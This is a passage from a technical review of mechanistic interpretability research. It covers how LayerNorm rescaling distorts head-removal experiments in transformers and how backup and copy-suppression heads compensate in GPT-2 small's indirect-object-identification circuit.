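Suppose a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head shortens the stream by 5%. The new logit is $9.5 / 0.95 = 10$, so the head seems to have no effect. In general, removing a head lowers a positive logit only if the head's share of the logit is larger than the fraction by which its removal shortens the stream.

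The formula also depends on where zero is, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the first term but not the model's probabilities. Rushing and Nanda therefore shift the logits so that their average is zero. A difference between two logits, such as the IOI margin, avoids the issue. Rushing and Nanda point out that even a ratio of 1.02 matters for two tokens whose logits are 10 apart, because it adds 0.2 to the gap, and a head's direct effect is often notable once it passes 1. The IOI margin is smaller, averaging 3.56, so the same ratio would add only about 0.07. Apart from constant terms, the final divisor multiplies the margin by a positive number, so it cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one.

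Normalisation alone can't explain why GPT-2 small's margin falls so little when its name-movers are removed. In Gong and colleagues' runs, the three name-movers contribute 2.519 of an initial margin of 2.574. If nothing else responded to their removal, 0.055 would remain, and the normalisation divisor would have to shrink about fortyfold to bring the margin back to the observed 2.29. Other components must therefore have changed their outputs.

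### A false interaction in two dimensions

The final normalisation can also make two heads appear to interact when neither affects the other's output. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and everything except the two heads contributes a total of (1, 3). Each head adds (1, 0), whether or not the other is removed. The logit is the first entry divided by the stream's Euclidean length.

| Heads present | Stream | Length | Logit | Damage | Damage with the length frozen |
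|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (3, 3) | 4.243 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| One | (2, 3) | 3.606 | 0.555 | 0.152 | 0.236 |
| Neither | (1, 3) | 3.162 | 0.316 | 0.391 | 0.471 |

Before rounding, the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages by 0.086. A joint-removal matrix would show the pair as a weak OR gate, as if each head could partly replace the other. With the length frozen at 4.243, the damage from each removal equals the head's contribution, and the interaction is zero. Both response entries are zero in either case.

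To see what determines the size of the false interaction, write $c_i$ and $c_j$ for the two direct effects in the intact model and $e_i$ and $e_j$ for the values of $S/S' - 1$ when each head is removed alone. If these add up when both heads are removed, then

$$I(i, j) = e_i c_j + e_j c_i.$$

Removing head $i$ makes head $j$'s contribution to the logit larger, which gives the first term. It also leaves less of the logit for $j$'s removal to amplify, which gives the second. In the example, the formula gives $2 \times 0.177 \times 0.236 = 0.083$. The remaining 0.003 arises because the two changes in scale are not exactly additive.

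For two heads with direct effects of 1 and scale ratios of 1.02, the false interaction would be 0.04, far below the 0.63 between heads 8.6 and 10.7 in the IOI circuit. But almost any pair of heads that write towards the answer should show some false interaction, so counting every non-zero entry as a connection would give connections nearly everywhere.

Even heads with no direct effect can show an interaction. Suppose the rest of the stream is (3, 1) and each head writes (0, 1), so neither contributes to the logit. Removing one head shortens the stream and so raises the logit by 0.125, and removing both raises it by 0.242. The interaction is 0.008. It is small here because the change in scale from removing both heads is close to the sum of the changes from removing each alone, but the difference is multiplied by the whole remaining logit, which may be 10 or more in a real model.

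### How much removal changes the scale

Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how large these effects are in real models. They isolated the final normalisation by removing heads from the last layer of Pythia models. In each Pythia layer, the heads and the MLP work in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalisation reads what the last layer's heads write. Any self-repair after removing one of those heads must therefore come from the divisor. GPT-2 would not isolate the normalisation this way, because its last MLP comes after its last heads and can also respond to the removal.

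One last-layer head of Pythia-160M was removed across a million tokens of text. Among the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale ratio was above 1 on 90.66% with resample removal, 98.75% with mean removal and 100% with zero removal. For another last-layer head, zero removal sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it, which the formula allows.

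The order of the three methods makes sense geometrically. Deleting a vector from a sum shortens the sum unless the vector points fairly strongly against the rest. Even a head whose output is at right angles to the rest adds length, which zero removal takes away. A resampled output has length too, so the stream gets shorter only if the original output was longer or better aligned with the rest. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it usually was better aligned, since the outputs of a model's components often point in similar directions. Picking tokens where the head had a large direct effect makes such alignment more likely, so the percentages probably overstate how often the scale shrinks on ordinary tokens.

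The differences between methods also vary by head. For head 11.3 in GPT-2 small, zero removal changes the scale far more than the other two methods do, but for another head in the same layer, all three have similar effects.

To extend the measurement to other layers, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs and attributed the remaining self-repair to the final divisor. On average, across many layers of several models, the divisor made up for about 30% of the removed head's direct effect. They describe this as a sign that the effect exists, not a precise estimate, and for good reason:

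- The average covers only the 2% of tokens where each head has its largest direct effect. Without this filter, many tokens have direct effects near zero, and dividing by them gives extreme values.
- Each token's percentage is capped between 0 and 100. Rushing and Nanda note that the result could therefore mean that the divisor's effect exceeds the head's entire direct effect in about 30% of cases. The lower cap also counts tokens where rescaling made the loss worse as zero, which raises the average.
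- Heads in the same layer differ widely, and the layer averages hide this.

The paper also sometimes describes the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair restores 0.3, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair. The figure also excludes the earlier normalisation steps. Any change they cause in a later head or MLP counts as that component's own response.

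A second measurement covers all tokens instead of a selected few. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) computes each head's direct effect in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, first with the final divisor frozen and then with it recomputed after subtracting the head's output. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the size of the recomputed effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. By the formula above, the difference is the change in scale multiplied by the remaining logit. It does not shrink just because a head contributes little to the answer, so the relative error is likely to be largest for such heads.

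### Repeating an experiment with the divisors frozen

Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling could account for the interactions they measured. Their method ranks heads by how much the effect of removing each one grows once the name-movers have been removed. The test matters because they remove heads by setting their outputs to zero, which tends to disturb the scale most.

They recorded the mean and the divisor at every LayerNorm in the intact run of GPT-2 small, then repeated the removals using the recorded divisors. To check the code, they also replayed the recorded values with no heads removed, which reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

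| | Ordinary removal | Divisors frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Score for identifying the eight backups (AUC) | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| Average growth, backups | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Average growth, other heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |

The score is the probability that a backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup. With 8 backups and 133 other heads there are 1,064 pairs to compare, so the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from about 63 to about 18. The backups kept 81% of their growth, so rescaling did not create it.

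The last row of the table explains most of the improvement. With ordinary removal, the average growth of the other heads was close to zero, but the frozen runs suggest that two effects were cancelling. Removing the name-movers makes some heads matter less, as expected for the S-inhibition heads, which work by steering the name-movers. It also shrinks the divisor, which inflates the effects of all the remaining heads. Gong and colleagues measure growth in squared logits, so a final scale ratio of 1.05 would by itself increase every head's effect by about 10%.

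Freezing the means as well as the divisors gave 0.978, slightly worse than freezing the divisors alone. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it cannot make independent heads interact, and there is little reason to freeze the means.

The control supports the backup result for one circuit, with three heads removed together. It does not show how much of an ordinary pairwise matrix comes from rescaling. It also freezes all 25 normalisation steps at once, so it does not separate the effect of the final step from the effects of those that change the inputs to later heads.

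### Whether the frozen result is the right one

Removing a head with the normalisation scale frozen measures the head's contribution while the other components are scaled as before. In an ordinary run the scale can change too, so the result shows what the model would do without the head. A researcher who needs one of these measurements can be misled by using the other.

Suppose that two heads each write (5, 0), the rest of the stream is (0, 1), and the logit is again the first entry divided by the length. The intact stream is (10, 1), with a logit of 0.995. Removing one head leaves (5, 1), with a logit of 0.981, and removing both leaves a logit of 0. The interaction is 0.966, so the heads behave almost exactly like an OR gate. With the length frozen, removing either head lowers the logit by 0.498, and the interaction is zero.

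The model works almost as well with one of these heads as with both, so the larger interaction is not an artefact, and the heads are substitutes for the purpose of predicting the effects of damage. But neither head changes what it writes when the other is removed, so neither is a backup that takes over the other's work. An interaction that vanishes when the divisors are frozen is therefore a real fact about the output, but it is not evidence that one head reads or responds to another.

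Some components may also work by changing the scale. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium. These have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so they do little to favour one token over another directly. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average made the model's predictions worse, but made no difference in a version of the model without LayerNorm. The neurons apparently depend on LayerNorm to adjust the model's confidence. An experiment with frozen divisors would therefore miss most of their effect, as it would for any attention head that worked this way.

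Freezing can also push a model further from its normal state. After an ordinary removal, the next layer still receives an input of the usual size. With a frozen divisor, the input may be unusually small or large. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) provides a test, though on single coordinates of the stream instead of heads. The study set four selected coordinates to zero at the input of every full-attention layer in two models, with the divisor either recomputed or held at its value just before the deletion. These are the average scores on four benchmarks:

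| Model | No deletion | Divisor recomputed | Divisor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Freezing reduced the damage in the smaller model and increased it in the larger one. We therefore cannot assume that ordinary removal always understates a component's importance and that freezing corrects for this.

There is a reasonable case for freezing the divisors when ranking components. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) treat them as constants when estimating importance from gradients, to measure each component's contribution before rescaling hides part of it. Together with two other corrections, this gave the best results on the circuit-finding part of the MIB benchmark. They report that freezing works much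 better when combined with a correction for double counting in products such as query times key, so the benchmark result is not evidence for freezing alone.

For a pairwise matrix, the safest choice is to compute each entry twice, once with the normalisation divisor frozen and once with it recomputed after the heads are removed. Any interaction that remains when the divisor is frozen needs another explanation. The part that disappears should be included when predicting how the model will behave under damage, but not in a diagram of which heads read the output of which others.

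### Models that run without LayerNorm

A model with no normalisation would provide an independent check, because its heads could not affect each other through a shared divisor. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) produced one from GPT-2 small by replacing each divisor with a constant, the average over a few texts. Replacing all the divisors at once damaged the model beyond recovery, but replacing them one at a time, with a little further training after each, worked. After about 500 million tokens, the model's loss on web text was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a copy that had the same training but kept LayerNorm.

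The collapse is not evidence against freezing in removal experiments, which use the divisors the model computed on the same text. Freezing therefore changes nothing until a head is removed. Heimersheim's constants, by contrast, ignore the differences between tokens, which are large for the first token of a text.

Heimersheim also found that the value inputs of attention layers were more sensitive to a fixed divisor than the query and key inputs. This could mean that rescaling matters more for what heads copy than for where they attend, but the finding is based on training stability, not on measurements of heads.

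Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered set of varied texts, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than for the best version with LayerNorm. In the small model without LayerNorm, the 49% gap between frozen and recomputed direct effects fell to exactly zero, as it had to with no divisor left to recompute. This confirms the cause of the gap but shows nothing more about the heads.

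Baroni and colleagues ran a more informative test on 480 IOI prompts. They replaced the residual stream at different layers and positions with its value from another prompt, and compared the real effects with estimates from gradients. Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate, although many researchers had blamed it for their errors. This suggests that the errors come from other non-linear steps, such as the softmax in attention, so a good deal of non-additive behaviour should remain on this task without normalisation. However, the test replaces whole residual stream vectors, so it does not measure interactions between pairs of heads.

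Heimersheim argues that the success of these models makes it less likely that frozen divisors hide anything important, but this goes somewhat further than the evidence. During fine-tuning, the model could have learned to replace whatever LayerNorm had been doing, so the result shows only that a model can work without LayerNorm. The confidence neurons show that GPT-2 medium does use it. Unlike the originals, the altered models are also overconfident, and in GPT-2 medium the share of heads that attend heavily to the first token fell from 55% to 45%.

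One could check this directly by computing both matrices for GPT-2 small with and without LayerNorm and seeing which entries persist. If a pair of heads interacted in both versions, normalisation could not be the whole explanation. A pair that interacted only in the original would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning might have changed the heads. Baroni and colleagues leave the study of circuits in their models to later work.

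### Extra normalisation in newer models

Many recent models have normalisation steps that GPT-2 lacks, and some of these break the rule that heads in the same layer cannot respond to each other. According to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), the first Gemma models from Google normalise only the input of each attention layer and MLP, while Gemma 2, 3 and 4 normalise the output as well. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out the result for Gemma 2. The layer first adds up the outputs of all its heads, and then divides the sum by its own scale before adding it to the residual stream. If $h_k$ is what head $k$ would otherwise write and $G$ is the learned rescaling, its actual contribution is

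$$\frac{h_k}{\mathrm{RMS}\!\left(\sum_m h_m\right)}\,G,$$

where the sum runs over all heads in the layer. Removing any one of them rescales all the others.

These changes can be much larger than those from the final divisor, because the sum contains one layer's heads instead of the whole stream. Suppose that two heads in a layer produce (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the layer divides their sum by its length. Together they write (0.6, 0.8). Without the first head, the second writes (0, 1), so its contribution grows from 0.8 to 1, an increase of 25%, although it computed the same output as before. Gemma 2 2B has eight heads in each layer. If all eight produced vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, removing one would enlarge the contribution of each of the others by 7%. A response matrix for such a model should therefore have non-zero entries within layers, and these would look like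 mild backup behaviour.

OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also normalises the outputs of its layers. *Peri-LN* (2025) groups it with Gemma 2, but the model's own report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), says this step replaces normalisation of the inputs. A change in the length of the stream therefore does not automatically rescale what later heads receive, unlike in GPT-2, although heads in the same layer still share a divisor.

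OLMo 2 also normalises queries and keys. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) explains that this stops attention scores from growing with the size of the raw query and key vectors. So if a removal only makes a head's input longer or shorter, the attention pattern stays almost the same, and only the values can pass the change on. But if the removed head supplied part of a later head's query, normalisation rescales the rest of that query. A query has far fewer entries than the residual stream, so one head's contribution may be a much larger share of the query than of the stream.

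A control that freezes normalisation in these models has to freeze the output, query and key divisors as well as the ones GPT-2 has. Freezing only the final normalisation would leave the new within-layer responses in place.

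## Backup heads that matter only after another head is removed

The backup name-movers in the IOI circuit are the clearest case of one attention head substituting for another. Removing them one at a time has little effect, so researchers usually find such heads by comparing how much each head matters before and after removing the heads it might replace.

### How the backups came to light

Wang and colleagues found the backups while checking whether they had missed any name-movers. Each group in the circuit contains several heads with much the same function, so they removed all three known name-movers at once and were surprised by how little the margin fell. They then repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the logits, with the name-movers still removed, and found that different heads now had the largest effects. Some were S-inhibition heads, and from the others they kept the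 eight whose effects passed their threshold.

The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend to "Mary" and copy it, much as the name-movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, while 11.2 attends mostly to the first "John" and copies that. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", but the paper describes it in one place as copying the name and in another as writing against it.

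Heads 9.0 and 9.7 come too early in the model to respond to the name-movers' removal, so they are not strictly backups. Wang and colleagues included both in their list because they chose heads by the size of their effect after the removal, not by how much that effect had grown.

Two later studies, *ObserverBench* (2026) and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), removed whole groups of heads and found the same overall behaviour. *ObserverBench* did this as a check before using the circuit to test methods that predict the effects of interventions. *Mechanistic Tomography* used 128 pairs of names in four wordings, with the names in either order. The backup heads appeared unimportant while the name-movers were working but became important once those were removed. However, the strongest interaction it found was between the name-movers and the negative name-movers.

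The reason models develop backup heads is unclear. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favours models that can work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause, though it may strengthen the effect in GPT-2.

### Copy suppression

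*Copy Suppression* explains why the negative name-movers respond. The paper studies head 10.7 on ordinary web text and finds that it mainly stops the model from repeating words too readily. Suppose the earlier layers predict "love" as the next word after "All's fair in love and". Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes a better completion such as "war" more likely. When the researchers kept only this behaviour, they preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

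In the IOI task, the word that earlier heads are copying happens to be the right answer. The name-movers write "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress it, though not by enough to change the model's answer. Without the name-movers, there is much less to suppress. Backup heads respond to the name-movers in the opposite way:

| Type of head | While the name-movers write "Mary" | Without the name-movers | Result for the logit of "Mary" |
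|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name-mover | Attends strongly to "Mary" and writes against it | Attends to it less | Falls less |
| Backup name-mover | Attends weakly to "Mary" and copies it a little | Attends to it more | Rises more |

Both responses raise the margin, and they correspond to the two patterns from the Hydra effect study, erasure and self-repair. The paper measured how much every later head's direct effect changed after the name-movers were removed, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. Much of the apparent repair in this circuit therefore comes from heads that stop lowering the margin.

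### Do these heads read the name-movers directly?

The removal experiment alone does not show that the later heads read what the name-movers write. For that, *Copy Suppression* turns to the weights. Let $E$ contain one vector for each of the 141 names in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, taken after the first MLP. The paper computes

$$M = E^\top W_{OV}^\top W_{QK}\, E,$$

where $W_{OV}$ combines a name-mover's value and output matrices, and $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices of a later head. The first half of the product gives what the name-mover writes when it copies a name. The second half gives how strongly that signal, arriving in the later head's query, draws its attention to each of the 141 names.

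The paper then ranks each copied name among the 141 names. A median rank near 1 means that the later head attends to whatever name the name-mover has copied, while a median rank near 141 means that the later head avoids that name. The negative heads favoured the copied name and the backups avoided it, as expected from the table above.

This calculation is good evidence of direct dependence because it includes no other component. It also shows that the dependence runs through the later head's query. But it describes how a head would respond to a name-mover's output alone, without biases or the rest of the residual stream. It also can't apply to every pair, since the four backups in layer 10 can read the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 but not that of 10.0, which is in the same layer.

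An experiment on the running model confirms the link for the negative heads. The researchers replaced only the input that these heads receive from the name-movers, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Head 10.7 then attended to "Mary" only 0.08 more than to "John", and head 11.10 only 0.0006 more. So the negative heads' preference for "Mary" depends almost entirely on the name-movers.

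The signal that the backups respond to is less clear. The researchers tested the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary", since a name-mover adds this when it copies the name. They changed the name-movers' contribution to the later heads' queries, with the normalisation divisor frozen. For most backups, it made little difference whether the change included that direction. In a second test, they added head 9.9's output to the queries at increasing strength. Adding only the part that raises the logit of "Mary" was enough to make the negative heads attend more to the name, but it did not reliably make the backups attend less. The backups must be responding to something else that the name-movers write, which the paper does not identify.

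### Conditional co-ablation

The backups in the IOI circuit came to light because researchers already understood the heads they replace and knew which logit to look at. Gong and colleagues developed a more general search, conditional co-ablation (CoAx). It requires a primary set, meaning the heads whose substitutes one wants to find, but no knowledge of the right answer. For the three name-movers, it works like this:

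1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Remove each of the other 141 heads alone, and measure how far the logits move from their intact values.
3. Remove all three name-movers together and save the new logits.
4. With the name-movers still missing, remove each of the 141 heads in turn, and measure how far the logits move from those in step 3.
5. Subtract each head's effect in step 2 from its effect in step 4, and rank the heads by the difference.

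A head that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is. A backup head scores highly because it matters more in step 4. On one graphics card, the procedure takes about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.

Each removal changes the logits of all 50,257 tokens, so the method needs a way to turn these changes into one number. If $v_t$ is the change in token $t$'s logit and $p_t$ is its probability in the intact model, the size of the effect is

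$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t.$$

This is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and removing a head lowers only the logit of "Mary" by 1. The effect is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Lowering both logits by 1 has an effect of zero, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. If only the logit of a token with a probability of 0.001 changed by 1, the effect would be about 0.001.

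The measure does not distinguish heads that help from heads that hurt, so a head whose harm grows would also rank highly. Squaring also favours heads that were already important. If a head's effect on the logits grows from 1 to 1.1, its score is $1.21 - 1 = 0.21$, while a head whose effect grows from 0 to 0.4 scores only 0.16. Gong and colleagues also tried dividing the second effect by the first, which removes this advantage but becomes unstable when the first effect is close to zero.

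### What tests on the intact model can miss

Gong and colleagues prove that some scores computed from the intact model cannot find a perfectly dormant backup. Their proof uses an example with a primary component, a backup and an irrelevant head. Both heads are equally active. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary is present and 0 when it is missing, and let $b$ do the same for the backup. The output is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b,$$

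and the irrelevant head does not appear in the formula at all.

| Heads removed | Output with the primary | Output without the primary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant head | 1 | 1 |

With the primary present, removing either head leaves the output unchanged. Their gradients also match, because the derivative of the output with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$. Any score based only on a head's own activation, gradient and single-removal effect must therefore give both heads the same value, even though their effects differ once the primary is removed.

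The theorem does not cover scores that compare heads with each other or measure where they attend, and some of these work well in practice. The IOI backups are also not perfectly dormant, since together they add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. Whether ordinary scores can find them therefore has to be tested experimentally.

The second theoretical result concerns what the comparison of the two states measures. As with damage, the change in any logit when a set of heads is removed is the sum of the interactions of all its subsets, counting single heads. Take name-movers A, B and C and a candidate $u$. Subtracting the effect of removing A, B and C from the effect of removing all four cancels every term that does not include $u$. Subtracting $u$'s own effect then leaves

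$$\begin{aligned}
&I(u,A) + I(u,B) + I(u,C)\\
&+ I(u,A,B) + I(u,A,C) + I(u,B,C)\\
&+ I(u,A,B,C).
\end{aligned}$$

The change in $u$'s effect is therefore the sum of its interactions of every order with the name-movers. This sum includes the third-order interaction that a pairwise matrix misses when any one of three heads is enough. However, interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

### How well it finds the documented backups

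Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight backup heads listed by Wang and colleagues. The score is again the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. AtP* estimates each head's importance from gradients, repeating the estimate with one layer's response blocked at a time to reduce distortion from self-repair.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
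| AtP* in the intact model, the best of the standard scores | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name-movers | 0.758 |
| AtP* after the name-movers' removal | 0.779 |
| Sum of each head's pairwise interactions with the name-movers | 0.927 |
| Change in AtP* between the two states | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Effect after removal divided by effect before | 0.984 |

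Most of the improvement comes from comparing the intact model with the model without its name-movers. Examining only the model without name-movers doesn't separate the backups from heads that were important all along. Among scores that make this comparison, the choice between gradients and actual removals seems to matter little, although the gradient version requires knowing which logits represent the answer.

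The pairwise result is encouraging for joint-removal matrices. Higher-order interactions add only 0.014 to the AUC, so pairs already contain most of the information needed to rank these backups. However, the pairwise calculation takes 567 runs, while CoAx takes 283, not counting the run of the intact model in either case.

The ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in how much damage their removal caused, how much it changed the logits, and their depth in the model. Removing these sets first gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so disturbing the model by a similar amount does not reveal the same backups. Removing the four S-inhibition heads first gave an AUC of 0.688, perhaps because this also disables the name-movers.

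The result also holds for different replacement values. The AUC was 0.941 with zeros, 0.974 with averages, 0.961 with resampled outputs and 0.963 with random values drawn to match a head's usual mean and spread. With two other sentence templates, it was 0.93 and 0.92. The freezing control described earlier rules out normalisation as the source of the signal.

The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name-movers. To avoid this, Gong and colleagues built a second list from the intact model. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and have weights suited to copying it, and grouped them by how much they contribute to the answer. The three largest contributors were the three known name-movers. The second list consisted of five weak contributors: three documented backups and heads 11.1 and 11.6. CoAx identified these five with an AUC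 of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removal. The original list of backups is therefore probably incomplete.

### How much of the repair the backups do

Removing the heads in groups shows how well each group can cover for the other:

| Heads removed | Sum of the single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

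Within each group, the joint damage is slightly below the sum of the damages from removing each head singly, so testing either group alone would not reveal substitution. The interaction between the two groups is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$, which is positive, as in an OR gate. Removing the backups reduces the margin by 0.30 when the name-movers are present and by 1.02 when they are absent. With all eleven heads removed, the margin is still 1.27, compared with 2.57 originally, so other components must also be supporting the answer.

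The direct effects point the same way:

| Heads | Direct effect, intact | Without the name-movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| All 133 others | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The backups supply slightly less than half of the heads' response. Gong and colleagues do not break down the change in the other 133 heads, but a large part of it probably comes from the negative name-movers suppressing "Mary" less, as *Copy Suppression* found. The smaller final divisor accounts for some of the change in both groups.

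To test whether the model relies on the backups' increased direct effect, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by 0.57 more than it did when the backups could respond. Their response is therefore a cause of the repair, but this extra loss is only about half of the 1.11 that they gained in direct effect. Presumably other components made up some of the difference.

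They also froze the eight heads that CoAx ranked highest, which caused a drop of 0.90, more than freezing the documented backups did. Freezing a random set of the same size caused an average drop of 0.27, with wide variation. But this test cannot identify backups by itself, because holding a negative name-mover at its usual output also prevents repair, since the head continues to write against "Mary". Freezing eight heads chosen because they are active at the same time as the name-movers caused a drop of 1.97, although only three of them were documented backups.

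Adding CoAx's heads to a circuit should make the circuit respond to damage more like the full model does. Gong and colleagues measured how much the margin falls when they remove the name-movers, both in the full model and in a circuit where every head outside it is replaced by its average. For a circuit without backups, the two falls differed by 0.47. Adding CoAx's top eight heads reduced the difference to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. The smallest difference, 0.18, came from simply adding the eight heads that matter most after the name-movers are removed. Only one of those eight was a documented backup, so a circuit can apparently come close to the full model's response without most of the documented backups.

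The reverse test was less convincing. If CoAx had found the right heads, removing the name-movers with either those heads or the documented backups should affect each sentence in about the same way. The margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random sets of eight heads. That is only a modest improvement over chance on a task with an intact margin of 2.57, though Gong and colleagues call the match close. Output probabilities matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47.

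### Whether backups switch on

The word "backup" suggests a spare part that starts working when the main one fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these heads are always responding to the name-movers, and that removal only makes the response visible. On their dose scale, where +1 leaves a signal unchanged and −1 reverses it, they model a component's contribution to the answer as a straight line:

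$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose of the earlier component's signal, $\gamma$ is how strongly the later component depends on that signal, and "own" is the later component's contribution that does not depend on it. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later component contributes more as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call this a counterweight. A spare part's contribution would instead stay flat until the signal had fallen far enough, then rise.

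Their main evidence comes from single directions in four larger models that classify statements as true or false. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

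Gong and colleagues' data fit this account well, although they describe the backups as dormant. They scaled the name-movers down gradually instead of removing them at once:

| Reduction in the name-movers' output | Size of the backups' output, relative to normal | Average further damage from removing one backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
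| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise by nearly equal steps, with no sign of a threshold. A researcher might therefore detect these backups by weakening a head slightly, which would disturb the model less than removing it. But the table averages over eight heads, some of which could respond more abruptly. Ahmad and colleagues' other three IOI heads did not fit the line.

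The substitution is still real under this argument, because a head with a steady negative response keeps the margin up when the name-movers fail. But the argument explains the substitution without the model needing a mechanism to detect a missing head.

### Where the method is weaker

Only 8 of the 141 candidates are on the list of documented backups, so even with an AUC of 0.941, a few highly ranked other heads can push backups out of the top places. CoAx's top eight contain four documented backups, and its top twenty contain about six. Ranking by the ratio of the two effects does better, with an average of nearly six in the top eight and all eight in the top twenty. Some of the misses may be due to the list itself, because it includes heads 9.0 and 9.7, which cannot respond to the removal, and omits others that may be backups.

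Simpler methods come close to CoAx on this circuit. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of each head's output tracks that of the name-movers across runs of the intact model. This co-activation score has an AUC of 0.93. Ranking heads by their attention to the correct name gives 0.96, but requires knowing what a name-mover does. Both methods benefit from all the documented backups being in the last three layers. When only heads from those layers are compared, co-activation falls to 0.776 and attention to 0.788, while CoAx still scores 0.909.

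Agreement with measured repair is much weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four groups of heads (name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads) in three types of prompt each, then froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much of the repair it carried. CoAx's ranking agreed with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only +0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even for the name-movers it was only +0.204. Most heads probably carry almost no repair, so their order is largely noise, which would lower the correlation. Still, the result gives little reason to trust the full ranking.

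Other models have no published list of backups to check against. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the original loss. Gong and colleagues therefore used a different test for eight other models. They removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads chosen by each method, then measured the damage on repeated random sequences. The table gives this damage as a multiple of the damage when the ten heads were chosen at random. In the last column, the ten are the model's next strongest induction heads.

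| Model | CoAx | Single removal | AtP* | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
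| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Removing the heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models, but CoAx did the most damage of any method in only four. Averaged over model families, AtP* scored slightly higher than CoAx (6.86 versus 6.70). The test also does not isolate backup heads, because a method could score well by choosing heads that were important in the intact model. It shows that CoAx finds heads that matter for the task, but not that those heads are backups.

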